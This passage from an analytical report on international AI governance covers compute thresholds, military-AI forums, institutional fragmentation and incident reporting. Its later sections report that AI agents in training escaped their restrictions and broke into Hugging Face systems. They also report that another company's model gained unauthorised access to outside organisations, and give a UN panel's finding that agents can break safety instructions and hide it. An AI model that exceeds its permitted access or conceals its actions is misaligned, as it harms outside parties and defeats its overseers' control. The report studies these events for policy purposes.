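People still disagree about who counts as an expert. In a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald, civil society groups that attended Bletchley warned that presenting a small part of the AI industry as the main experts on risk could concentrate power further. This is the best argument against a narrowly technical agenda. Companies own the models and employ many of the people who understand them, so a discussion confined to model behaviour favours the companies. The remedy is probably more technical work by people outside the companies, which would require public money for testers and a legal right to access the models.

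### Whether measurement is neutral ground

Defenders of technical work argue that it should come first because rules depend on measurements, and because rival governments that disagree on values can still agree on measurements.

The first reason is sound, and it applies equally to the subjects the critics care about. A ban on discriminatory hiring software is hard to enforce unless someone can say how much worse one group must fare before the software breaks the rule. A ban on releasing models that help novices make biological weapons needs a test of how much they help.

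Some evidence supports the second reason. The American safety institute survived a change of president because both administrations wanted to know what advanced models could do. By contrast, a UN committee split badly in November 2026 over a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI for development. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a result of 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, while the EU said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun.

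But the pattern is inconsistent. The General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building without a vote, so development does not always divide governments. The United States withheld its support from the second Safety Report, even though the report makes no policy recommendations.

Measurement can also be political. Governments often use the computing power that went into training a model as a rough measure of its abilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have brought its developer extra duties in Europe but fallen below the American threshold. To choose a number, a government had to decide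 how many harmless models it was willing to burden in order to catch a dangerous one, and whose companies would carry the burden, and no experiment could settle those questions.

The choice of test languages is a less obvious example. The network of safety institutes found weaker safeguards in languages other than English. An English-only test would have missed this, and the people at greater risk would have had no evidence to cite.

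In September 2026, diplomats fought over technical wording at UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats deleted phrases during the final 15 hours that required AI weapon systems to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. If the account is right, the two governments saw that a reliability requirement could limit their armed forces.

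Technical work is not neutral, but it can make a disagreement narrower and easier to examine. For example, two governments that disagree over whether to set a training-compute threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations can count the models each threshold would cover. There are few comparable ways to check a promise to make AI "human-centric".

### Military AI and its separate forums

Military use is the most consistent gap in the table. The Council of Europe convention also excludes national defence, and the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue may deal only with non-military AI. The gap exists because governments with strong armed forces do not want civilian forums to limit what those forces can do, not because of too much interest in model testing. Diplomats have sent the subject elsewhere.

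| Forum | Who takes part | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus; others may attend | Will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027–28 |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) | Most governments, with companies and researchers; the organisers did not invite Russia | Next summit in Nairobi in April 2027 |
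| UN exchanges on military AI | All UN member states, with outside groups | Held a first meeting in June 2026 |
| US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI | States that choose to endorse it | The United States has suspended its work on it |

Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes this arrangement as fragmented. The expert group, which began in 2016, is the oldest of the four and has a narrow subject, autonomous weapons. UN guidance defines these as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that finds and attacks a tank on its own meets this definition, but software that only recommends the tank as a target to an officer does not.

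The REAIM summits and the UN exchanges also cover such software. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Participants in the June exchange worried that faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement, so an error could kill civilians or escalate a conflict. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary information sharing, but did not agree on any. Russia opposed all binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

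The parties to the weapons convention faced a similar division in Geneva in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Because the parties decide by consensus, these objections blocked a mandate for treaty talks. The conference instead told the experts to write a text and postponed the decision on its legal force. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding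 rules.

The General Assembly can act by majority, so no single country can block it. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records how much support the subject has there. But a treaty would not bind the main military powers if they refused to join, so some governments still prefer the slower route.

The REAIM summits have lost support. More than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. Soon after the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted only 40 endorsements, none from the United States or China. The official list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45.

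Keeping military AI separate has some advantages. Disarmament diplomats know the laws of war, and several governments might have refused the civilian texts if these had restricted their armies. The main drawback is that the Scientific Panel may study only civilian uses, even though armies and companies can use the same general-purpose models. The UN's disarmament research institute partly filled the gap in June 2026 by launching a centre for research and training on AI, peace and security, but Just Security points out that the centre cannot replace talks between governments.

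Most states at the June exchange wanted a new UN process open to every member, and many favoured a working group. China also supported a new process. Russia said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers, but the United States could make that impossible by staying away. In October, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the UN was starting a new effort on military AI. The General Assembly also adopted the Korean and Dutch resolution on military AI for a third year, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

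## What fragmentation costs and what it allows

Military AI alone has four forums, and civilian AI has many more. Researchers were asking whether this fragmentation would do harm before most of the forums existed. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to weigh what governments would gain and lose from a single global body for AI. It defines *centralisation* as how far one institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a subject. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy falls under hundreds of agreements.

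### One central body or many

Two of their six considerations favour a central body, two favour many bodies, and two depend on how governments design the central one.

| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political weight | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements multiplied the costs of travel, reporting and staff |
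| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones |
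| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades |

No AI forum has come close to the WTO in *political weight*. The EU has the strongest rules, but Chatham House finds that many governments that might have copied them have turned elsewhere. Without a strong centre, rules can also conflict for a long time. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged the use of HFCs, potent greenhouse gases that then became a problem for the climate treaties. Correcting this took nearly three decades. AI forums have not produced such a clear contradiction, probably because their texts are so loosely worded. Their lack of weight is easier to see in what they leave undone. When the summit hosts stopped writing about severe risks, for example, no other body could make them resume.

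The warning about *efficiency and participation* has proved the most accurate. Cihon and colleagues expected simultaneous meetings around the world to shut out groups with little money, and the overlapping conferences of July 2026 had much the same effect on small ministries. They also expected separate bodies to compete for the same few machine-learning experts. Two international scientific assessments now review much of the same research, and Yoshua Bengio chairs or co-chairs both.

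The record on *slowness* is mixed. Britain arranged the Bletchley summit within months, while the UN took almost a year and a half to appoint the members of its Scientific Panel after agreeing to create it. But the Council of Europe's treaty has also been slow, even though it involves far fewer countries. The argument about *brittleness*, that a central body may break or fail to adapt when circumstances change, looks stronger. Cihon and colleagues point out that a group of institutions fails completely only if all of them fail at once. The Safety Report and the safety institutes carried on after the summits changed their subject. If the summits had been the only AI body, that work might have ended.

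A central body would also give lobbyists a single target. But Cihon and colleagues add that many separate bodies favour whoever can afford to send people to all of them. Anthropic, for example, has been more active than most governments and than almost any charity could be. It signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, files Hiroshima reports, was invited to the G7 summit in Évian and has an executive on the ITU's new commission.

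At the extremes of the trade-off between breadth and depth, the 90-country New Delhi declaration requires almost nothing, while the EU's 27 members accepted binding duties. Cihon and colleagues hoped that dividing a subject into separate agreements would let major powers join at least a few. So far the United States and China have mostly chosen undemanding texts such as New Delhi's.

*Forum shopping* has become common, and powerful countries have again been the most successful at it. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 the next year, so talks moved to the OECD, and the plan became GPAI. China has since founded WAICO, and the United States has created Pax Silica. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have been less successful. By 2019 they were threatening to leave the weapons convention for a new forum, as an earlier campaign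 had done to win a treaty against landmines. Seven years later, the convention's expert group is still the main forum for the talks.

Some policy coordination has happened without a central authority. Lawmakers in several places use the OECD's definition of an AI system, and GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work. Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching for contradictions between forums, cooperation between them, and problems that none of them covers. They suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could review the results. They were open to a well-designed central body, but thought that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

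### Whether the forums are converging

*The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, is the first systematic map of these institutions. Guey and colleagues, who build on it for their own sample of fifteen cases, report that it covers more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and only a weak division of labour among them. Geith's related conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, uses data from 2015 to 2024 and describes the field by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

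The weak division of labour is probably the most important of these findings. A hundred institutions need not be wasteful if each has its own job, but in AI governance several bodies have written general principles that cover much the same ground, while very few can test a model or enforce a rule. The concentration in Europe also makes it harder for officials from Africa or the Pacific to take part, since the OECD and UNESCO are in Paris, the Council of Europe is in Strasbourg and the ITU is in Geneva. The data stop before the UN's Panel and Dialogue and WAICO began work, so they do not cover the main attempts to move the centre elsewhere.

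*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) reports more hopeful findings from researchers at Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, who studied 1,041 policy documents produced by major international bodies over a decade. The article gives the number of bodies as nine but names eight: the UN, the OECD, the WTO, NATO, the African Union, ASEAN, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. The researchers found that the bodies had similar priorities, including accountability for automated decisions, help for workers, data protection, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. They had expected rivalry between the United States and China to divide the bodies.

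*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) explains the method for 327 of the documents: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. A large language model first sorted passages by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and used network analysis to map how the themes connect. All four bodies gave priority to the same ten themes, including digital transformation, education and skills, work, climate policy and gender equality.

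The researchers call the pattern *functional equivalence*, meaning that different rules can do the same job. On transparency, for example, APEC's documents emphasise human officials who authorise and oversee decisions made with AI. ASEAN's documents call for telling people when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union's documents call for explanations that make sense in the local culture. Turobov argues that all of these let people examine, contest and correct an AI system's decisions. If so, governments could accept one another's rules without making them identical.

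This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Themes such as "digital transformation" are so broad that almost any AI policy would touch on them, and policy documents show what officials wrote, not whether anyone could contest a decision. The bodies also reached their priorities less independently than Turobov suggests. Indonesia belongs to APEC, ASEAN and the G20, and the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD's.

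*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) gives another reason for caution. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena examined 84 sets of guidelines. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, the guidelines appeared to share a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant and how to apply them.

Suppose a bank uses AI to reject loan applications. If the rules require only that a manager approve the system, a rejected customer may never learn that AI was involved and so has no reason to challenge its use. If they require only a notice, the customer knows about the AI but may find nobody with the authority to correct a mistake. Both rules could count as transparency, but they protect the customer differently. The conflict is sharper over data, where the African Union's documents emphasise control over African data and APEC's promote moving data across borders. Turobov and colleagues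 see both as sensible responses to different economies, but a company that wants to store African customers' records abroad would get nearly opposite advice.

The Bennett School's findings are good evidence that very different forums want to work on the same problems. This shared interest makes joint projects easier to start, but it does not show that a company that meets one forum's standards would meet another's.

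### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past their restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. No person directed the individual steps. Because the incident involved two companies and raised questions for many governments, it is a useful test of what the forums can do.

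| Forum | Did OpenAI have to report to it? | Could it investigate? | Could it require changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, if the AI Act covers the incident | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| OECD | No | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | No; reports are voluntary and yearly | No | No |
| Summits and safety institutes | Not under the public commitments | Only with OpenAI's cooperation | No |
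| Council of Europe convention | No; not yet in force | No | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | Only by studying the evidence others provide | No |
| US–China incident channel | No; announced in September 2026 | No | No |

Only the EU's AI Office had real powers, and it regulates a single market. Under the AI Act, companies must report "serious incidents" to it without undue delay and explain what they have done about them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident has to be to require a report.

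Lawyers also disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely reason is that the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, whereas these agents were still in training and testing. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the law required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

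That uncertainty already matters. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no official report on a separate security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. But if a regulator has to learn of incidents by other means, the reporting requirement is not working.

In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Anthropic received a request because one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.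 Other governments could ask the same questions, but no international forum gave them a right to the answers.

The OECD's role was to inform people. Its public monitor of AI incidents has an entry on agents that escaped their test environments. An OECD blog post of December 2026 names Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as the developers involved in such cases. The post, which represents only the views of its three authors, recommends reducing weak points and limiting how far damage can spread, to prepare for harm that nobody can predict well.

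### What the Scientific Panel published

The fullest account from an international forum came on 21 September, about two months after the incident ended, when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The Panel used disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluator METR and wider research. It found that greater capability can help agents find loopholes and hide what they are doing. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones.

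In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide this. Bengio said that three conditions had come together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it.

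*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel misplaced its emphasis. According to the paper, the agents did what their training and surroundings made likely, and the brief presents a company's poor oversight as a puzzle about machines. The paper also objects to wording that attributes human motives to software. It argues that existing corporate liability rules are reason enough to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

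Their criticism is useful but somewhat one-sided. The Panel acknowledged the security failures, and the brief discusses liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss and of covering losses too large for one company. A company can also be careless with a system whose behavior its developers do not fully understand. How much each of these problems contributed affects which institutions should respond. Courts and national regulators can deal with one company's negligence, but a flaw in common training methods would affect developers in several countries.

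The brief's best argument for international work is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. A developer in California might treat an escaped agent as an isolated fault if it never hears of a similar case in Beijing. The Panel described reporting systems like those in aviation and nuclear power as options, but its mandate prevented it from recommending one. The Paris Call of November did not set one up.

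### Proposals for connecting the forums

The least disruptive proposal is to divide the work more clearly among the existing bodies. Turobov would build on what each already does well, such as the OECD's policy expertise and the UN's legitimacy. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, use internet governance as a model for sorting the work into layers. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) also think that strengthening the existing institutions is the most desirable and realistic course.

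Kerry and colleagues go further and see some duplication as an advantage. They compare the forums to the internet, which has no central government and whose many routes keep traffic moving when one fails. Several forums can likewise try different approaches and back one another up. They also acknowledge a warning in the comparison, since engineers had to add much of the internet's security and privacy protection later. A backup also helps only if at least one forum can do the job, and in the Hugging Face case most of them lacked the same powers.

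For incidents, the OECD might sensibly collect reports through its monitor, while the Panel looks for patterns and national regulators investigate and order changes. But nobody can assign these jobs. Governments would have to agree on them separately in each forum, and China and the United States do not belong to all the same forums.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, proposes a more modest way to link texts, using "anchors" and "hooks". An anchor provides the basis for other work, and a hook builds on it. For example, the OECD's definition of an AI system could be an anchor, and a law that uses it a hook. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a discussion of the idea agreed that fragmentation can cause problems without deliberate mapping and coordination. A good map would help a small ministry find texts it can reuse but would not give anyone new powers.

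Mutual recognition of tests would save more work. If Kenya accepted results from Singapore's safety institute, a developer could avoid a second test and Kenya would not need a large laboratory of its own. Both countries would first have to agree on what a test measures. The network of safety institutes has started on this, but tests of agents are still hard to reproduce, so it would be safer to start by recognizing tests of simpler systems. Mutual recognition would also have done little about the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a developer's own training and testing.

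The Safety Report and the Scientific Panel could share a database of studies and divide up the reviewing. Merging them completely would be riskier, because the Safety Report depends mainly on British money and staff, and UN members will review the Panel in September 2027. Keeping both makes it more likely that at least one survives. However, Bengio helps to lead both, so a warning that appears in both does not amount to two fully independent findings.

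The most ambitious proposal is to create a new agency. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea of an agency for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to OpenAI's leaders in spring 2023, but considers a collection of institutions more likely. Bayer (2025) argues that an International AI Governance Organisation is possible and essential for preventing catastrophe.

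Proposals for "one agency" differ widely. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts them into seven models, including bodies that build scientific consensus, agree on norms, coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions or respond to emergencies. The UN and the clubs already do some of the work on consensus, norms and regulation. The Hugging Face incident showed that enforcement and emergency response are missing, so a new agency would add most if it could inspect developers and coordinate an urgent response.

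Those are also the powers that governments are least likely to give it. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI industry when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. The two countries that build most frontier AI could therefore shut inspectors out. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis. If so, governments would do better to design it beforehand, because in a hurry they are more likely to create the badly designed body that Cihon and colleagues feared.

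The Council on Foreign Relations article *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended the hope of coherent global rules, and that governance will increasingly develop where people use AI, such as in banks, drug laboratories, hospitals and city governments. The argument is convincing for many everyday harms. A banking regulator that knows local lending law can examine an unfair credit model and order the bank to stop using it without waiting for a summit. Large companies can also afford lawyers to deal with incompatible rules, though a start-up that wants to sell in ten countries may not be able to.

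The article is about the adoption of AI, and its argument is much weaker for dangers that arise before anyone adopts a system. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no bank or hospital was using them yet, so no bank or hospital regulator would have been watching them.
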